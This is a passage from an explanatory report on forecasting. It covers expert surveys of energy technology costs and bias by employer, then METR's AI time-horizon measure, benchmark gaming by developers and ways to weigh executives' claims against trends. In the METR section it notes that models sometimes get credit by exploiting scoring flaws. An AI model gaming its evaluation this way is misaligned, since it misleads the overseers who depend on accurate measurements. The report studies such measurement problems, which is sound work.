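For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts were higher than the actual 2019 cost. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is a change across the whole energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. Trend models can't predict such a change, and although experts could have in principle, their forecasts were also too high. If one change caused all five misses, they are closer to one observation than to five, and are weak evidence that costs will keep falling faster than forecast.

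Other forecasts from the period also underestimated progress. Quartz reported that the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir compared offshore wind cost forecasts made in 2014 with actual costs and found that costs fell much faster than any of the forecasts had predicted. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes a database of 1,100 expert forecasts related to electric trucks, which together suggest that battery packs will cost around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a price they reached in 2024.

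The same article recommends using experience curves instead. Battery costs have fallen 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, and a curve with that slope fits past prices almost perfectly. But fitting past prices closely is much easier than forecasting well. The article also reports that production has grown 60% a year, and projects a price of $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. If both trends continued until then, packs would cost about 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the projection presumably assumes that growth will slow. Over 26 years, that assumption affects the projected price far more than the curve's fit to past prices does.

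Experts revise their forecasts when costs fall. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* covers a second survey of wind specialists, about five years after the first. They expected cheaper wind power than in the first survey, partly because costs had already dropped. That is sensible, but it means that expert forecasts partly follow the cost trend after a delay.

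Meng and colleagues also compared expert and model forecasts of the 2030 costs of ten technologies. The experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. The models' cost forecasts were lower than the experts' for modular technologies, made up of many small, similar units, and higher for less modular ones. The 2030 results will be a better test because the researchers published these forecasts before anyone knew the outcome.

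### Whether commercial interest explains the errors

Many of the experts who take these surveys work for companies that sell the technology, but the experts in the 2019 comparison mostly expected clean energy to cost more than it did. Commercial bias can't explain errors in that direction, because it would be expected to make cost forecasts too low. Comparing experts by employer is a more direct way to look for bias.

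*The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Anadon, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined three surveys of American and European specialists. The 67 respondents gave 393 median estimates of what it would cost to build a reactor in 2030, excluding interest during construction. The estimates ranged from $506 to $14,156 per kilowatt of capacity and averaged about $4,800. Around 45% of the experts worked for public institutions, 28% for universities and 27% in industry.

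Industry experts expected costs 32% higher than academics did, and public-sector experts 14% higher, after the researchers adjusted for reactor type, the expert's region and the government research funding that each question assumed. (The 32% is a difference in logarithms read as a percentage, and the exact gap is about 37%.) Anadon and colleagues suggest that people in industry think more about labor, materials, licensing and permits, which academics may overlook. American experts expected lower costs than Europeans, perhaps because reactors had been built more recently in Europe, where they had run over budget.

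Nobody can say who was right until 2030. If the Vogtle reactors are representative, the more pessimistic industry estimates will probably be closer, at least in the United States.

Academics aren't neutral either. Experts in these surveys estimated how much government research spending would lower costs, and in two of the surveys they recommended budgets of 1.5 to 20 times the current one. A nuclear researcher who depends on grants has some reason to be hopeful about what research can achieve.

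The evidence that an expert's employer affects forecasts of solar costs is weaker than it first appeared. *The impact of expert selection, elicitation design and R&D assumptions* (Anadon, Liu and colleagues), an early draft covering 66 experts in five surveys, reported that private-sector experts were the most optimistic about the cost of solar electricity in 2030, but only their difference from public-sector experts was statistically significant. That difference reversed when the researchers dropped the estimates that came without a dollar figure for research funding, a third of the total. The peer-reviewed version, *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions* (Verdolini, Anadon and colleagues), used data from 65 experts, 39 of them in the main analysis, and concluded that an expert's employer did not affect median estimates.

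How researchers asked the questions seems to have mattered more. In the draft, experts interviewed in person gave median solar cost estimates 50% to 70% lower than those who answered online, and they were also more optimistic in the published version. Each survey had different experts, which may explain some of this gap. The surveys took place between 2007 and 2011, and the year made no consistent difference, even though panel costs fell dramatically over that period.

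### Who gives the narrowest ranges

Experts can also be overconfident. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence*, pooled 16 surveys of 169 experts on five energy technologies. They measured confidence as the gap between an expert's 90th and 10th percentile estimates divided by the median, so a smaller number means more confidence. An expert who gives 6, 10 and 14 cents for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles scores 0.8.

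Academics' ranges were about 12% wider than those of private-sector experts. The table breaks this down by technology, using figures from a preprint of the study.

| Technology | Number of estimates | Academics' ranges compared with private-sector experts' | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 678 | 12% wider | yes |
| Nuclear | 322 | 21% wider | yes |
| Solar | 162 | 1% wider | no |
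| Biofuels | 110 | 4% wider | no |
| Bioelectricity | 66 | 2% wider | no |
| Carbon capture | 18 | about the same | no |

The 12% is therefore mostly a result about nuclear power, which supplied almost half of the estimates. The nuclear result is itself uncertain, because Anadon and colleagues had analyzed many of the same answers with a different statistical method and found that nuclear experts' ranges didn't differ by employer.

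People in industry may give narrower ranges because they know more, and a narrow range is a fault only if it misses too often. The researchers couldn't check this because the study compares forecasts for 2030. The experts' poor results against 2019 costs suggest that their ranges are generally too narrow, but widening them by 12% would help little. If their ranges from the 10th to the 90th percentile contained the true cost half the time instead of the intended 80%, and their errors followed a bell curve, widening every range by 12% would raise that share to only about 55%.

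These surveys already included steps to prevent overconfidence. Nemet and colleagues describe an online nuclear survey that first showed experts how badly scientists had judged the uncertainty in their own estimates of the speed of light. Experts then gave the extremes before the median, so that they wouldn't fix on a central figure and add a little to either side, and were prompted to imagine how the true cost could fall outside their range. Experts who answered in person still gave ranges 33% wider than those who answered online or by mail, mainly because they gave lower best-case costs. An interviewer's repeated questions may have made them consider possibilities they would otherwise have skipped.

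Optimism can also come from expertise. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of forecasting methods in health care, reports that in technology surveys in Germany and Austria in the 1990s, the experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable tended to be more optimistic than those who rated themselves somewhat lower. People who know a technology best often work for the companies that make it, so a study that compares forecasters by employer can't easily separate the effect of money from that of knowledge or enthusiasm.

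The studies that compare experts by employer show which groups disagree, but not which are wrong. They give little evidence that industry experts talk up their own technology in surveys. In the nuclear surveys, the clearest case, industry experts did the opposite.

### Survey answers and public promises

We can't assume this result holds for executives. An engineer who fills in a research survey has little to gain from any particular answer. Anadon and colleagues refer to some of the nuclear respondents only by number, so an investor couldn't trace their answers to a company. The researchers also choose the quantity and date to be forecast, and they ask for a bad outcome as well as a good one.

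A chief executive speaking to investors chooses what to forecast and when, seldom has to describe the worst case, and may need the listeners' money for the company. *A non-academic perspective on the future of lithium-based batteries* notes that startups have to forecast costs to win funding, and that overly aggressive timelines can attract naive investors. An unreliable engineer has less reason than an unreliable executive to prefer an optimistic answer, so in Bovens and Hartmann's model the same forecast should carry more weight when it comes from the engineer. Investors already discount some of the optimism in executives' earnings forecasts, but the nuclear results give no reason to accept a reactor company's advertised price without a discount.

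None of these studies directly compares forecasts made in surveys with forecasts made in public. Researchers could do this by finding people who had made both kinds of forecast about the same quantity and scoring both against the outcome. For now, the reasons to treat them differently are incentives and the separate records of each group. Executives have often promised too much, while the experts in the 2019 comparison mostly expected too little progress. But those records cover different technologies and kinds of prediction, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the setting.

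### Forecasting without a long record

Some technologies are too new for a trend forecast, so forecasters have little choice but to rely on experts. Researchers have proposed two ways to do this that avoid some of the problems with ordinary surveys.

A hybrid elicitation alternates between consulting specialists in the technology and people who understand public policy and how new products spread. An engineer may judge correctly how cheap a battery could become without foreseeing that governments will subsidize electric cars. In a pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who had no help. Wider ranges are probably better, because experts' ranges often miss the outcome, but the pilot didn't test whether the wider ranges contained it more often.

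In Sievert and colleagues' method, experts rate a new technology's design features rather than predict its costs. They chiefly rate how complex it is and how much each unit has to be adapted to its site or user. Among technologies with long records, costs have tended to fall more slowly for complex and customized ones. Researchers then find older technologies with similar ratings and apply the range of their measured experience rates (the fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative production) to the new one.

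Suppose a new machine costs $1,000 and its makers expect cumulative production to double ten times. If experts rate it as simple and standardized, and the costs of similar technologies fell by 15% to 25% per doubling, it should end up costing between $56 and $197. If they rate it as complex and customized, and the costs of similar technologies changed by between -5% and +5% per doubling, the range is $599 to $1,629. These rates are invented, but they show how much the forecast depends on the ratings. The ratings are also easier to check than a cost forecast, because other engineers can judge the design themselves.

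Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026), in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, applied the method to new kinds of geothermal power, which generates electricity from underground heat. They first analyzed cost data for 206 of the 514 conventional plants built over seventy years. Costs rose by about 20% each time global capacity doubled (90% confidence interval 3% to 41%). Interviews with 51 specialists helped explain the increase. Developers used the best sites first, the rock differs between sites, and a drilling crew can take two years to become fully effective. Within the United States, however, costs fell by 18% per doubling, which suggests that builders learn when they stay in one region.

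Two newer geothermal designs depend less on finding hot water underground. One fractures the rock so that water can flow through it, and the other circulates fluid through sealed wells. Mueller and colleagues concluded that in suitable places both may improve faster than conventional plants, but that they are unlikely to get cheaper worldwide as quickly as other renewables have.

A 2024 report by the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, also consulted experts but projected that geothermal costs could fall by as much as 80% by 2035. The measured record of conventional plants can't rule out a drop that large for new designs. As Atouife and Jenkins found for electrolyzers, how far costs fall will also depend heavily on whether the new designs share an experience curve with the older ones. If they don't, a few dozen plants could amount to several doublings of cumulative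 production.

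## How AI progress is measured and who controls the numbers

The companies that build the leading AI systems decide who can test them and when, and they publish many of the figures used to measure progress. Solar forecasters can extend a record of market prices that no single manufacturer controls, because thousands of buyers and sellers set them, but AI progress has no such price. If an AI company supplies both the promise and the trend, an analyst who compares them is still relying on the company's word.

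The nonprofit METR produces the best-known measure of AI progress that doesn't come from an AI company. This measure, called the time horizon, is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, where length means how long the tasks take skilled people.

### How METR measures a time horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average and are paid to do each task as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Every task has an answer that a program can check.

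METR then runs each AI model six times on every task, with software that lets the model use a computer. Models sometimes get credit by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, so reviewers check suspicious runs and rescore them.

Next, METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives its average on the original tasks as roughly 0.6, which means that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. For a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours, the curve then looks like this:

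| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The 80% time horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. METR plots the horizons of the leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

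A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks rather than being 50% on each. One model with a horizon of a little over two hours succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of about that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The curve since 2025

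*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about 110 minutes. It also noted that the trend might have sped up since 2024. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* recalculated the doubling time with 228 tasks instead of 170.

| Models released since | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
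|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The time horizon of a single model is much less certain than the doubling time. METR put Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with an estimate of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66. In January she had forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, but by early March she thought this was much too low.

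In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update for METR with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time was about 110 days.

That is close to what an analyst would have forecast in January. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and assuming a doubling every 131 days, she would have expected about 36 hours by the date of the update. The interval for the doubling time gives a range of 25 to 55 hours, before allowing for error in the starting point. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

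Outsiders can check METR's calculations because it publishes much of its data. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked them to allow for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR (2026) estimated in March that adjusting for noise in the task lengths might instead lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

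The doubling time is more reliable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Such an error is like a speaker's consistent bias. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and that is harder to rule out because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it judged to take eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

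### METR's own list of limitations

In January 2026 METR also published a list of limitations by one of the original paper's main authors, who thought many readers overstated the precision of the results. The error band had usually been a factor of about two in each direction, and it was widening because METR had too few long tasks to challenge the newest models.

All the tasks are self-contained and require no knowledge of a particular company or code base. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, and METR had no tasks in which the model talks to a person partway through. A 50% horizon is therefore closer to what a new contractor could do than what an experienced employee could do in the same time. Some work is worth handing over only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR's suite is too small to measure success rates of 99%.

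The horizon depends heavily on the kind of work. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. The author still stood by the long-run slope that the project set out to estimate, one doubling every six or seven months.

Automatic scoring is probably the most important limitation for forecasters. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks and works best when a program can check the answer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) made this point about METR's original tasks. Progress on those tasks may therefore be faster than progress on others.

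The November update gives some support to that worry. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How developers can still affect the results

METR tests models that AI companies control. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among its past partners, and these companies have given it access to models and free use of them. A company that disliked METR's results could make the next evaluation slower or more difficult. METR's policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR trusts the figure, which limits a company's ability to suppress a bad result. But METR doesn't test every model, and it warns readers not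 to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable ones.

Companies also supply some of the evidence that the tests measured what they were meant to. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers increased its confidence that the results weren't misleading. Giving the answers some weight is reasonable, because a company would take a serious risk by lying to an evaluator, but it means the outside evaluation relied partly on the word of a company with a stake in the result.

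METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI doing research and development, which appeared in a February 2026 risk report. It found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and poorly framed. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence that the public couldn't see. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from a November 2026 report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

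A company also decides when a model becomes public, and METR plots each model at its release date. With a doubling every 131 days, a model held back for six weeks would appear about 20% lower relative to the trend than if released at once. If every company waited six weeks, the curve would shift later but keep the same slope. If the waits grew longer each year, progress would look slower than it was. The public curve also leaves out models that companies never release. OpenAI's published chart of its training progress includes an internal model that was ahead of anything the company had on sale.

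Developers can also raise their scores by training on tasks like those in the test. According to the forum post *How to game the METR plot*, the paper behind most of METR's longer tasks describes each of them, and many in an important range were cybersecurity contests. A company could therefore train on similar contests, though the post offers no proof that any did. METR keeps the tasks themselves private and requires companies that run models for it to retain no data, but it can't stop them from training on similar tasks.

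Training that modestly inflates measured horizons would not change the trend much. If it had no effect at the start of 2023 but inflated horizons by 50% three years later, a measured doubling time of 131 days would correspond to a true one of about 141, because 50% is small next to growth of more than three-hundredfold. The same inflation would matter much more in a comparison of two models released in the same month.

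### A leaderboard with private tests

Choosing which scores to publish can distort results more than training can. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by having visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analyzed about two million of these comparisons and found that the operators let a few companies privately test several versions of a model and choose which score to publish. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

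The best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 27 equally good versions of a model each had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top score would average about 20 points above the true level. Meta's versions weren't identical, so part of its gain was presumably real. But the experimental version Meta promoted had ranked second, and the version it released to the public later ranked 32nd.

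Singh and colleagues also found that companies had unequal amounts of Arena data to learn from. They estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 models with publicly available weights had together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The leaderboard's operators disputed some of the figures and argued that it wasn't unfair for some companies to submit more models than others.

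The test was nominally independent because members of the public cast the votes. The companies could still influence the result, since they controlled which attempts counted.

### Grading measurements by independence

It helps to grade a figure by how many of the choices behind it the company made.

| Grade | Example | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| Company remark | An executive's estimate of how much code AI writes | Everything, including the definition |
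| Company metric with a stated method | OpenAI's success rates on its researchers' tasks | The data, the timing and whether to publish |
| Public benchmark run by the company | OpenAI's score for its o3 model on FrontierMath | The model version, the settings and which scores to report |
| Test that outsiders design and run | METR's time horizons for public models | Access, release dates and what the model trained on |

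FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows how much the last two grades can differ. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of it, which many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 the following April, and it solved about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version, with more computing power and on a somewhat different set of problems, so the gap doesn't prove that it cheated. But anyone who had added the 25% to a series of scores from outside testers would have overestimated the ability of the model that customers could use.

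A company can also make its model look better by choosing which measure to cite. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but Fable led on software engineering, 167 to 164, so both companies could truthfully claim first place.

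A low credibility grade is a reason to look for bias, but a company's numbers aren't always biased in its favor. Naam compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had published about real work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap comes from Naam's method, which converts scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons, and from researchers giving AI harder and messier tasks than METR does. Still, the company data were less flattering than the extrapolations, which makes them more believable as a guide to what AI can do in practice.

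Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. A growing gap would be a more serious problem for trend forecasts because it would affect the slope. But four months is a short period, and researchers may have changed the tasks they handed over.

Independent tests of AI models on real work are still rare. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that led Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

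### When a measure runs out or changes

A test can distinguish models only if some of its tasks are too hard for them. Once a model solves nearly every task, the next model can't score much higher even if it is much better, and a forecaster may mistake this ceiling for a slowdown.

METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, has no maximum score, but it still saturates when METR runs short of tasks that strong models often fail. With only a few such tasks, one lucky success can move the estimate by hours. On the old tasks, the top of Opus 4.5's confidence interval was 4.4 times the estimate, and adding long tasks reduced this to 2.3 times. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

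The usual remedy is a harder test, but a new test can change the measured trend without any change in AI. METR's January revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The new tasks cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

Combining results from the old and new task sets can distort estimates of growth. The later of the two GPT-4 versions had a time horizon of 8.5 minutes on the old tasks and 3.6 minutes on the new ones. Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks is 89 times GPT-4's horizon on the same tasks, but only 38 times its horizon on the old ones. METR avoided this problem for the period since 2023 by testing 14 models on both sets. Testing the same models on both sets is the best protection against a false break in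 the trend, but it is possible only while the older models are still available.

Hours may also be an uneven scale for AI capability. In *General capability* (2026), Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, found that the time people need for a task was a good guide to its difficulty for AI, except for a kink between about 2 and 30 minutes. Leading models passed through that range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the apparent acceleration in those years could come from the scale.

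Switching to a completely different measure can create an even bigger break. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, after the first stage of training and before reinforcement learning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, and notes that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own sped up at the same time.

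Loss leaves out much of what makes models useful. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch AI's index, mostly because of reinforcement learning. Someone watching only the loss would have missed that improvement and then seen a dramatic acceleration in 2026, whereas the index alone would have shown the reverse.

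METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers, which affects test scores but not loss. Another explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the jump to two years of delayed pretraining improvements that arrived together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions but doubts a third possibility, that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement.

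Anthropic's figures fit the idea of a catch-up reasonably well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December. METR thought the curve also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it hadn't been as flat beforehand. The two companies used different text, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable. Both curves are company metrics, and until outside tests show a similar jump, OpenAI's is better evidence of a change in its pretraining than of a trend break in AI as a whole.

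## Combining a trend forecast with an executive's claim

An analyst with both a trend forecast and an executive's claim about the same milestone can average them, giving more weight to whichever usually has the smaller error. She should first subtract the executive's usual bias from the claim, because otherwise part of the exaggeration ends up in the average.

### Weighting by precision

Suppose the trend puts the milestone in 2030, give or take 2 years, and the corrected claim puts it in 2028, give or take 4. "Give or take" here means the standard deviation of the forecast's error. A forecast's precision is one divided by the square of that figure, so the trend has a precision of 1/4, or 0.25, and the claim has 1/16, or 0.0625. Each forecast's weight is its share of the total precision, which comes to 80% for the trend and 20% for the claim:

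(0.8 × 2030) + (0.2 × 2028) = 2029.6

Adding the executive's claim to the trend forecast moves the predicted date by about five months and slightly reduces the standard deviation, to 1.8 years.

The analyst will seldom know the executive's typical error well, but the combined date changes little with it. The date is 2029.4 if the typical error is 3 years and 2029.8 if it is 6 years.

### Errors that both forecasts share

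The calculation assumes that the two forecasts err independently, which is doubtful when the executive has seen the same charts as everyone else. If the public curve is misleading, it will mislead them both. J. M. Bates and the economist Clive Granger published a version that allows for this in 1969, in *The Combination of Forecasts*:

claim's weight = (σt² − ρσtσs) / (σt² + σs² − 2ρσtσs)

Here σt is the trend forecast's typical error, σs is the speaker's, and ρ is the correlation between the two errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The trend gets the rest of the weight. The table uses the same two forecasts as before.

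| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Weight on the claim | Combined date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2029.6 |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 2029.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 2030.0 |
| 0.75 | −25% | 2030.5 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the executive's claim adds no information to the trend forecast. Suppose the executive reads the date off the public curve and then adds a random error of 3.5 years. The squared errors add up to 2² + 3.5², or about 16, so the executive's typical error is about 4 years, and its correlation with the trend's error is about 0.5. In general, the claim gets zero weight when ρ equals σt/σs.

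Above that point, the weight on the executive's claim is negative, so mathematically the analyst should move the forecast away from the claim. This is risky in practice because nobody knows the correlation precisely enough to rely on it. Setting a negative weight to zero is safer.

### What an executive can add

An executive's claim deserves weight only if the executive knows something that isn't in the public trend data. At an AI company, this could be how well an unreleased model performs or how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Executives also control spending. When OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki announced the goal of automated AI research by March 2028, he described it as the company's internal plan and said the dates might be quite wrong. The date is a weak forecast, but the plan is evidence of where OpenAI will spend its money.

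An executive's claim adds to a trend forecast only if it goes beyond what the trend already implies. If the length of tasks AI can handle is doubling every few months, a claim that AI will soon handle tasks twice as long adds nothing. A claim that an unreleased model is already a year ahead of the trend does add information, and someone can eventually check it.

With a long enough record, the analyst can measure this. For each past forecast, she notes how far the corrected claim and the outcome each were from the trend forecast. Suppose five claims were 3, 2 and 1 years earlier than the trend and then 1 and 2 years later, while the milestones arrived 1 year earlier than the trend, on trend, 1 year earlier, 1 year later and on trend. Fitting a line through zero gives a slope of 0.26, so outcomes moved about a quarter as far from the trend as the claims did. If neither forecast is biased, this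 slope is an estimate of the weight in the formula. Five cases are too few to estimate it precisely, but a slope near zero over twenty cases would be good evidence that the speaker's claims add little to the trend forecast.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, had to decide this without such a record. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) notes that some respected researchers at AI companies kept predicting automated AI research sooner than the group did. The group gave these claims little weight, since many other researchers expected it to take longer. But it reasoned that some people inside the companies expecting automated coding by 2029 must count for something, because if nobody there had expected it, that would have been a good reason to doubt it.

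### Checking private information

In 2026 outsiders got an unusual chance to check what insiders knew. METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on models, computing power and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

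The main published measurement was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Scores had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos models. The acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included. He was surprised that others were surprised, because people at the companies had been saying this for months. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had itself published an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

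Anthropic redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so readers have to trust METR's judgment of data that only METR and Anthropic have seen. This is still much better than trusting Anthropic alone, because METR could publish its conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material.

Anthropic's public statements may also have understated its progress. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it conceded that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning threshold, which gives the company a reason to round down. In its *Review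 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. By early November Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### Adjusting statistical forecasts by judgment

Businesses have combined statistics with insiders' judgment for decades, and some have kept records of the results. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. At each company, software forecast demand for a product, and planners could then change the forecast, supposedly to account for information the software lacked.

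Planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts worse, probably because planners usually had a specific reason for a large change but were often just tinkering when they made a small one.

Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve a forecast than downward ones, and they were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests a general bias toward optimism. Planners may cut a forecast because they know a customer has cancelled, but raise one only because they hope a promotion will do well.

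Planners, like managers who forecast quarterly earnings, soon find out whether they were right, so their adjustments are probably better than an executive's guess about a technology years away. The pattern still suggests that an executive's warning that progress will slow deserves more weight than a promise that it will speed up, especially when the speaker gives a specific reason. Moore's 1975 forecast of slower doubling and Gelsinger's warning about heat were both of this kind. If a corrected claim differs only slightly from the trend, the analyst can usually ignore it.

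### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

Changing a trend forecast to match the most ambitious forecast by an AI company is a large adjustment in the direction that planners get wrong most often. In March 2025 Anthropic sent recommendations for an AI action plan to the White House's science policy office. Its announcement said, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". By "powerful AI", the company meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. A company could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

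Anthropic's wording varied. Its submission said only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Amodei had written in an earlier essay, which the announcement cited, that powerful AI might come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Anthropic never gave a probability.

That November Ryan Greenblatt, who had graded Amodei's forecast about AI-written code, tried to make this one testable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He assumed that Anthropic meant about a 50% chance. He took "powerful AI" to include the ability to fully automate AI research, most remote scientific work within a company, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He would call the forecast false if AI systems obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

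Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, after giving some weight to Anthropic's view. His estimate was low mainly because METR's trend pointed to a much later date. Extending the trend gave a time horizon of about 16 hours at the end of 2026, far short of what automating a research laboratory would take.

He then worked backward to find what 2026 would have to look like if Anthropic was right. He started from AI 2027, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, and compressed 27 months of it into 17. The speeds in the table below show how much faster research engineers work with AI than without it.

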